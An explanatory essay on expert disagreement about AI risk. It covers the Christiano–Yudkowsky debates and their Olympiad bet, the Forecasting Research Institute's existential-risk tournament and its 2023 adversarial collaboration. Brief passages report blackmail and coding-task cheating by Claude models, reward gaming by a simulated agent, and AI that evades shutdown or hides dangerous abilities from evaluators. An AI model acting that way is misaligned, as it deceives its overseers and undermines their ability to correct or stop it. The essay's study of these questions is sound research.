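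Shah then remarked that this was "not in fact the crux of disagreement". They agreed that fairly safe AI could do this kind of work, but disagreed about how hard it is to align large neural networks, and therefore about whether the work would be enough. They discovered this within about forty minutes of Shah's first concrete examples. The exchange suggests that the question "can AI help with alignment?" is too vague to be a crux for bootstrapping.

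### The search for a bet

Christiano complained in September that Yudkowsky kept describing past breakthroughs as surprises for people like Christiano without saying beforehand what he himself expected. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything that would happen by 2025.

Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. He might have bet on "literally anything else" over Christiano's forecast. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would exceed a particular number, because products that fail to make money surprised him no more than they surprised Yudkowsky.

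They also considered whether the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, but Yudkowsky could win a bet against it only when the world ended. Christiano also predicted that the chip-maker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky declined to take the other side, so he earned no credit when Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world.

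Money would have been the easiest measure of sudden progress, but the debaters couldn't use it because Yudkowsky thought a company might build something able to end the world without ever having had a product that regulators would let it sell. Christiano said his main update from the September debate was learning that Yudkowsky held this view, which is an update about Yudkowsky rather than about AI.

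By November, Christiano was willing to bet on "any event you want to name", preferably one related to AI, and expected to outperform Yudkowsky on almost any category of question. Yudkowsky could not name an event on which Christiano had a firm view. He said that whenever he tried, he heard that the present world was too different from the conditions Christiano had in mind. He admitted to having the same problem, because he thinks most of the future is hard to predict.

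When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Christiano gave some, such as a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have fully self-driving cars in 2024. He also said that a big commercial application arising from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. But most of his forecasts were moderate, so no single event could refute them. He argued that Yudkowsky could not win much by pointing to occasional events that Christiano had thought 10% likely. Yudkowsky would have to give such events a higher probability beforehand without losing as much on the 90% of cases in which nothing dramatic happened. Testing that would have required dozens of forecasts from both men, which they never made.

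### One result, two readings

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, a new system that learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's earlier system MuZero had used 200 million frames. Yudkowsky suggested that this might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI, because learning efficiency had apparently jumped at the frontier of the field.

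The two figures differ by a factor of 2,000, but MuZero had also reached higher scores, so a better comparison is the number of frames it would have needed to match EfficientZero. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated that MuZero would have needed about four times as many as EfficientZero. Christiano then guessed that progress on this benchmark had been roughly fourfold, twofold and fourfold in successive years, which was unremarkable. Few people had been working on the benchmark, and MuZero had not been the best system at learning from so little play.

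Yudkowsky replied that the last step to dangerous AI could come from a similarly neglected area, so he saw the neglect that made Christiano discount the result as part of what made it a precedent. Christiano thought jumps could happen in small fields but not in fields that attract huge investment, and he expected anything close to transformative AI to be at least a thousand times less neglected than this benchmark.

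Karnofsky then asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the claim once he heard the fourfold estimate. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. He had first imagined a ten- to hundredfold improvement, and said that a fourfold improvement over two years was "legit not an update", because software normally improves at that rate. He was still unsure whether the estimate was right, but an agreed number had removed most of this disagreement. They would have avoided a long argument if they had agreed beforehand on how large an improvement would count.

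### The Olympiad bet

They agreed on only one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest where the world's best school pupils attempt six very hard problems. Christiano's February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives the terms. Christiano put the chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

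Neither man had put much work into his number. Yudkowsky had doubled a public forecast of about 8%. Christiano had started below 4%, then looked through ten past contests and found that a competitor could often win gold by solving only four problems. He therefore raised his estimate for gold and kept the 4% for the narrower claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

The bet is scored by how much the result would shift the trust of an observer who starts out trusting both men equally. Following Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies his trust in each man by the probability that man gave to what happened. The winner's gain in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of his probability to the loser's, so one bit doubles the observer's trust in him relative to his opponent.

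| Result | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Winner's gain | Observer's new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit | 67% Yudkowsky, 33% Christiano |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | Christiano gains log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits | 48% Yudkowsky, 52% Christiano |

Yudkowsky had more to gain because both men thought gold unlikely. By his own odds, each expected to gain only a little on average, about 0.05 bits for Yudkowsky and 0.04 for Christiano. It would take 20 to 25 such bets for either to expect a one-bit lead. Christiano also conceded that an observer might reasonably change their view much less than the formula implies, since the bet only compared a few hours of thought by each man.

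He wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind, and said a bronze or silver would not. Gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. It would also raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because he would take gold as evidence that progress depended more on engineering effort and social factors than on the slow, steady scaling of machine learning. He would also suspect that he was generally too sure of his forecasts.

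A Google system solved four of the six problems in 2024, enough only for silver. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42, according to the announcement reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, and that was enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Both models failed on the sixth problem, so Christiano's narrower prediction held that year.

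Forecasters in a large 2022 tournament also underestimated the chance of this result, but traders on the prediction site Manifold did better. Soon after the bet, one trader pushed the market's probability of a gold medal down from 58% to 40%, which was still far above either man's estimate. Yudkowsky would have scored about 1.3 bits worse than someone who had said 40%.

### What the result changed

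Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano seems to have said publicly how much the gold medals changed his views. Christiano had said in advance that such a result would make him more worried about short timelines and sudden takeoff, but three and a half years of other AI news had presumably changed his estimates as well. After the bet was resolved, one reader said he had lost track of which models of the world it was supposed to compare.

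Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about what AI could do. Evan Chen, the American team's coach, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is brutal. The models solved the five problems rated 5 to 25 but not the sixth, which was rated 50. AI had already solved a problem rated 30 that May and one rated 40 the year before, so the five were within its known abilities and the sixth was far beyond them. A more usual spread of difficulty would have made the contest a better test. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, since each model wrote five proofs without a logical gap and had only one attempt at each problem.

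This is compatible with Christiano's planned updates, because Epoch AI was comparing the models with those from a few months earlier, while Christiano was comparing them with what he expected in 2022. Much of the news had arrived before the contest. About five months beforehand, the price on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was already about 81%. Christiano had also seen that luck would matter, because an AI with four contests to try might well get convenient problems in one of them.

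Christiano had also warned that the bet tested few of their deep disagreements. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, so the bet did not test their views of intelligence. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and theorem proving had attracted too little money to test his claim that crowded fields progress smoothly. They had looked for a disagreement on these larger questions that they could bet on, but found none. They bet on when AI would reach a certain level, although their dispute was about how abruptly it would get there. The step from silver in 2024 to gold in 2025 does not look especially abrupt.

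Judging by the logs, the debates changed few minds about AI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could not remember Christiano's arguments for gradual progress changing his views at all, though the success of deep learning had changed them a lot. Ngo, quoted in the open discussion that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, thought further debate would probably run into the same underlying disagreements. He thought it would be more productive for critics to learn Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to derive his conclusions themselves, and then look for clearer cruxes.

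### The charge that pessimism is unfalsifiable

In 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that a worldview that makes no distinctive predictions should not claim credit for predicting well. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher version of this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about weaker systems, and say that the book offers none. They do not ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence.

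Their main example is the book's treatment of friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally doubt the motives of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or how easily developers would make them behave well, and later maintained that their theory had always allowed for this.

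They also reject the claim that people will get only one try. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but could not take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar middle range of power in which developers can find and fix problems. Christiano held largely the same position in 2021. One reader who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum used Yudkowsky's old counterexample, the sudden rise of humans over other species.

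Another reader argued that the most worrying behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, so its absence today proves little. The reader added that when researchers do provoke such behaviour in today's models, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. The first point is a fair defence of the theory's logic, since a claim about powerful systems can be true without showing up in weak ones, but it also means that present-day evidence can give the theory little support.

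Yudkowsky and Soares claim some support from the behaviour of present models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Barnett and colleagues object that these are recognisably human vices rather than signs of an alien mind. A forum reader who sided with them added that Yudkowsky did not discover such failures. In a 1998 experiment, for example, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

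Conservation of expected evidence limits how the two men can use this list. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of seeming friendly if their theory is right and a 99% chance if it is wrong. A friendly model is then very slight evidence against the theory, while an unfriendly one favours it by 5 to 1. They can therefore treat bad behaviour as much stronger evidence than good behaviour, but if they count the blackmail in their favour, they must also give some weight to its near-disappearance from later Claude models.

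In the open discussion that closed the series in 2022, Soares complained that almost nobody describes a hopeful future in enough detail to show that its parts are consistent. An optimist may assume in one argument that the AI is powerful enough to solve alignment, and in another that it is weak enough to be safe. He urged Shah to describe one such future to Yudkowsky in full.

The Olympiad bet shows that Yudkowsky could make a testable prediction and win. But that prediction was about AI's capabilities, and Barnett and colleagues are asking what his theory predicts about AI's motives.

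## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

Yudkowsky and Christiano would have needed dozens of forecasts to compare their views properly, but they agreed on only one bet. A few months later, from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In it, 169 other people answered 59 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, argued about their answers, and could win money for explaining them well.

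The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who forecast the near future accurately tend to share a view of the distant future. If they do, a track record could help settle disputes like the one over bootstrapping.

### Design and rewards

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-run questions, such as who will win a foreign election. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helps lead the institute, had identified them in earlier tournaments. The experts studied one or more of the risks at universities, companies or think tanks, and about 30 specialised in AI.

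Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, describes its four stages in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers combined superforecaster and expert teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

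The tournament offered cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. For short-run questions, the institute also set money aside to pay the most accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule penalises a forecast by the square of its error. Under that rule, someone who is 70% sure of an event expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, but 0.25 if they say 90%.

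### Reciprocal scoring

A small payment in 2100 would not motivate people to work hard in 2022, so for the distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants gave their own estimate of each risk, which earned no reward, and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 but expects the median superforecaster to say 1%. If that median is 0.4%, she is off by only 0.6 percentage points and scores well. The argument for the method is that she can't see the superforecasters' answers, so she has to consider what careful people would conclude from the evidence, which should lead her to consider the evidence herself.

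In an earlier experiment, Karger and his colleagues tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could check. They paid one group for accuracy, paid another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave the third no reward for either. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward conformity. Suppose the same participant finds a strong new argument that raises her own estimate to 20%. If she expects the superforecasters to miss or dismiss it, she will score best by still predicting 1% for them. Someone who believes 0.5% and assumes that everyone else does too will score even better without any special knowledge. In the XPT she could record her own 20% separately, but if the organisers had asked for only one number and rewarded it in this way, she would have had a reason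 to hide her real view.

In a post on AI risk written with Rose Hadshar, the institute reports that the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The institute says that if good reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy, these lower estimates deserve more weight. It also points out that the superforecasters were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who had often discussed forecasts with one another, but not at predicting the experts.

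### How far apart the groups were

The table gives each group's median estimate for 2100, as of the end of the tournament. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the AI question, extinction included a human population below 5,000. For AI and nuclear war, "experts" means only the experts in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
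| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The groups agreed about the risks from asteroids and other natural causes, for which there is a long record, so the experts did not give higher estimates for every risk. The groups were also fairly close on the pace of AI. The median expert expected advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2060. They differed much more about AI's effects on the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

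A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, so agreeing on when AGI will arrive would have left most of the dispute unresolved.

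When the teams summarised their reasons, some of those who were hopeful about alignment mentioned that AI might help with AI safety, which is the basic idea of bootstrapping. Others replied that safety work was falling behind AI development and that people might get only a few attempts.

All these estimates depend partly on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median 2% risk of extinction from AI. When the researchers first showed them the odds of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people apparently picked the lowest odds on the list, because when the researchers removed the lowest examples, several chose the new lowest. Nobody repeated this test on the superforecasters or experts. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected them to be less susceptible, but the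 difference between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% is small compared with the change in the public's estimates.

### Few minds changed

The organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. They had expected argument to eventually bring people to similar probabilities, Avital Morris and the institute wrote in a post on future research.

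Over the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on even this convergence. He suggests that the experts may have been responding to the news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time.

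The superforecasters' median fell slightly. It should have risen if they had learned from the experts' arguments, so at most one side persuaded the other.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if the participants were careful Bayesians. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions because the right answer wouldn't embarrass them any time soon. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

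The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of a sudden takeoff should give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. The second is better evidence, because the worried participants made a factual mistake about their opponents. It also suggests a less flattering explanation of why people with low risk estimates did well at reciprocal scoring. Most participants had low estimates, so those who assumed that others agreed with them were usually right.

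Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggests that they may differ from other participants in how fragile they think the world is, although he notes that one could also expect AI to make the other risks worse. If he is right about fragility, some of the disagreement was not specifically about AI, and people whose worry comes from a general sense of fragility would have little reason to change their minds after a good argument about alignment.

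### Complaints about the debate

Participants had more practical explanations. In comments on the institute's announcement, one wrote that they had never had a comment-thread conversation that changed both people's minds, and had kept wanting to set up calls instead. Another spent about 90 minutes on one initial pandemic forecast. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten most of their reasoning. They had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, whose notes often seemed hasty, and they would have preferred teams of three to five.

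Participants on both sides complained about a lack of expertise. One thought that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. Another didn't think they deserved the title of superforecaster, which the organisers had apparently given them. They recalled a teammate who believed that humanity could die out only if God decided to end the world.

Karger watched the discussions as they happened and agrees that the quality varied. Some were excellent, and others reminded him of "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some unproductive exchanges, an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinion. Other exchanges worked well because one person pointed out a fact the other had overlooked.

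Karger responds to the complaint about effort by saying that critics can make it about any study, and that participants in earlier studies of these risks put in less effort. A follow-up in which 22 people argued about AI for much longer also produced very little convergence, which is reasonable evidence that more hours would not have been enough. The follow-up doesn't address the criticism from participants who blamed the format, much of which Karger accepts. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

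He also concedes that the experts were a convenience sample, recruited partly through professional networks, and that some were younger than people might expect. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But selection could also have narrowed the gap between the two groups. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told Karger they weren't taking part because they didn't think the risks were real.

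According to a reader of the full report, 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropout matters little for the final medians, since the people who stayed barely changed their answers, but calls it a big problem for judging how much the tournament changed people's views.

### The first results

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that presumably counts each date within a question separately. It published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, along with a summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

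Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The institute looked at three tests for language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). It also looked at the Olympiad gold medal that Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet on. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

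| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

All four results came from the same surprise, that AI was improving faster than people expected, so together they probably favour the experts by closer to 4 to 1, the ratio for the Olympiad result alone, than to 65 to 1. An observer who had trusted both groups equally would reach about 65 to 1 by multiplying the four ratios as if the results were independent, a mistake like the one in the earlier example of six safety findings with a shared flaw.

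The experts were also no better than the superforecasters at predicting technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

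Individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. Forecasters could do well on such questions by expecting the world to carry on as before. The results are therefore little evidence of who would foresee a break from past patterns, which is the subject of many arguments about AI risk.

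### Whether a track record can settle the matter

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

One reason is that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave similar median forecasts on the short-run questions. Where both groups gave the same forecast, the outcome could not show which of them was right about 2100. Morris and the institute drew the same conclusion in their post, and decided that future tournaments should reward people for finding good questions as well as for answering them.

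The lack of a correlation might also reflect the small number of questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI. But more questions like these would not necessarily help resolve the disagreement about bootstrapping, because someone can be very good at predicting test scores without knowing whether people will spot a mistake in an AI's alignment research. A useful track record would have to come from questions about that kind of research that optimists and pessimists answered differently.

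The next large set of XPT questions comes due in 2030, and the superforecasters and experts do differ on some of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. If AI can automate research as soon as Anthropic thinks plausible, either result may come too late to inform decisions about bootstrapping.

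## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Participants in the earlier tournament had divided their time among 59 questions on several subjects, so they may have failed to persuade each other because they never fully understood the other side's arguments.

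*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) considers four possible explanations for the dispute: the two sides haven't engaged with each other enough, they expect different things to happen by 2030, they disagree only about what happens after that, or they reason differently about the future in general. *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

### Who took part and what they did

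The organisers chose 11 "sceptics" from tournament participants who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them, and the organisers found others through a wider search. The sceptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, which is different from doubting that bootstrapping would work.

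Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call, usually with a moderator, with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. As extra preparation, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century, and most attended question sessions with experts on AI risk.

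Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and also considered some from the parallel conditional trees project. The organisers turned the best ideas into 37 forecasting questions, all but one of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe after a "no", using the rule that a person's possible later credences must average to their present one. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

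### Small changes of mind

During the collaboration, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group became less worried.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but much of the change had little to do with the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. Three of the six credited the political response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another, who had compared the arrival of AI to the arrival of *Homo sapiens* among other human species, went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding the evidence less bleak than they had thought. One did credit the discussions, which had persuaded them that AI might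 take over without quickly killing everyone.

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One sceptic said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that if it changed, it would almost certainly go up. They then realised that their forecast was probably already too low, and planned to multiply it by ten. This change of mind followed from conservation of expected evidence and required no new fact about AI.

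Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that poor engagement was probably not the main cause of the dispute. At the end, they asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups produced similar lists. Both groups said that sceptics rely on the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong and the lack of real-world evidence, and that the concerned group relies on the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless.

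They call this evidence moderate in their summary and strong in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate. The organisers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them. The extra reading and expert sessions also went mostly to the sceptics. The study was therefore a better test of whether more exposure to the case for worry would persuade sceptics, which it didn't, than of whether the concerned group would respond to a similar effort from the other side.

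### Measuring a crux

The organisers used two measures to compare possible cruxes. The value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about the disputed claim from the answer to a question. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people.

Call the catastrophe U and the possible crux C. The VOI calculation starts with a measure of how far a new credence p is from an old credence q, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

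D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. The VOI is the average size of the change, weighted by the person's own odds:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

A question's VOI is also the improvement a person expects in their logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. VOI is high if the answer is uncertain and would change the person's credence a lot. A question about an event that would greatly change their credence still has a low VOI if they are almost sure the event won't happen. In *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public archive of the study's data, a sceptic known as Eve put the risk at 3% whether or not AI played a part in major cyberattacks, so that question had a VOI of zero for Eve.

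Using logarithms gives weight to proportional changes in probability. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is tiny in percentage points, but the organisers thought it often mattered more than a rise from 15% to 18%. They also expressed each VOI as a share of the maximum, which is the VOI for that person of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. This makes it easier to compare people who start out nearly certain with people who don't.

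A question's VOD is the two people's current disagreement minus their average disagreement after learning the answer. The disagreement between credences a and b is D(a, b) + D(b, a). Calculating the average requires a single probability for C, but the two people usually give different ones, so the organisers used the geometric mean of their odds. They call a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux.

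Suppose A and B give these estimates:

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 5% | 60% | 55 points |
| Chance of the crux event | 20% | 70% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if the event happens | 13% | 72% | 59 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 3% | 32% | 29 points |

If the event happens, both become more worried, but A's estimate rises by 8 points and B's by 12, so they end up further apart. If it doesn't happen, A's estimate falls by only 2 points and B's by 28. B was expecting the event, so its absence would surprise B much more than A. The question is a good crux even though one of its answers would widen the gap.

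A's odds on the event are 0.25 and B's are 2.33. The geometric mean is 0.76, or a probability of about 43%. The gap between A and B once the answer is known would therefore average about 42 points (0.43 × 59 + 0.57 × 29), down from 55. On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement would fall from 0.80 to 0.51, so the VOD is 0.29, or 36% of the original disagreement. The VOI is about 7% of the maximum for A and 10% for B.

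If the event happens, the gap grows in percentage points but shrinks slightly on the logarithmic scale, to 0.73, because A's estimate more than doubles.

### The best questions for 2030

No question in the study came close to the one in this example. The strongest convergent crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could make effective plans to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an independent group that tests AI for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic gave such a conclusion a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

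Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, a total of 121 pairs. The pair with the median VOD was a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, and the question would be expected to remove about 5% of their disagreement.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
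| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe after a positive finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe without one | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The combined chance of a positive finding is about 22%, so the gap would shrink by about one percentage point on average. Almost all of the convergence would come from Yael becoming less worried after years without a positive finding. Other sceptics would respond much more strongly than Blake to a positive finding. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but that sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

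Members of the same group also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but another, Ume, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a misaligned AI with these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so one that did was probably aligned. Others thought a positive finding would show that evaluations were working, or would lead to better regulation. The same problem could affect bootstrapping, because researchers might see an AI that reports a flaw in its own alignment as either dangerous or reassuringly honest.

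The wording also caused trouble. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study asked what evading shutdown meant. The phrase could include an AI arranging for spare copies to start automatically, or it could require the AI to break into secure computing clusters and run there, which would be far harder.

Another convergent crux was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best AI in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Both groups would take this as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself. The median concerned participant gave it a 15% chance and the median sceptic 2%.

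Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI before deployment. Some of the six had no value because of how the organisers had worded them. For instance, both groups cared about whether AI would seek power as a means to other goals, but many members thought that four published examples of this would be too easy to produce.

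Most of the disagreement about 2100 is therefore not about these events. Sceptics also had little room to change their minds. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% forecast already contributes the full 0.1%. There may be better questions that nobody in the study thought of, but participants started with about 250 ideas, so good cruxes are probably hard to find.

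### Questions about alignment research

Four of the concerned group's five most informative questions for 2030 were about alignment, alignment researchers or signs of misalignment, and two of those were versions of the METR question. The table gives each group's median answers and includes the other top-five question, about war, for comparison. It also includes a question about a language model that never describes violence, which ranked lower but would have changed the concerned group's estimates a great deal.

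| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk (if it happens / if not) | Sceptics' risk (if it happens / if not) | Share of maximum VOI for the concerned group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.04% |
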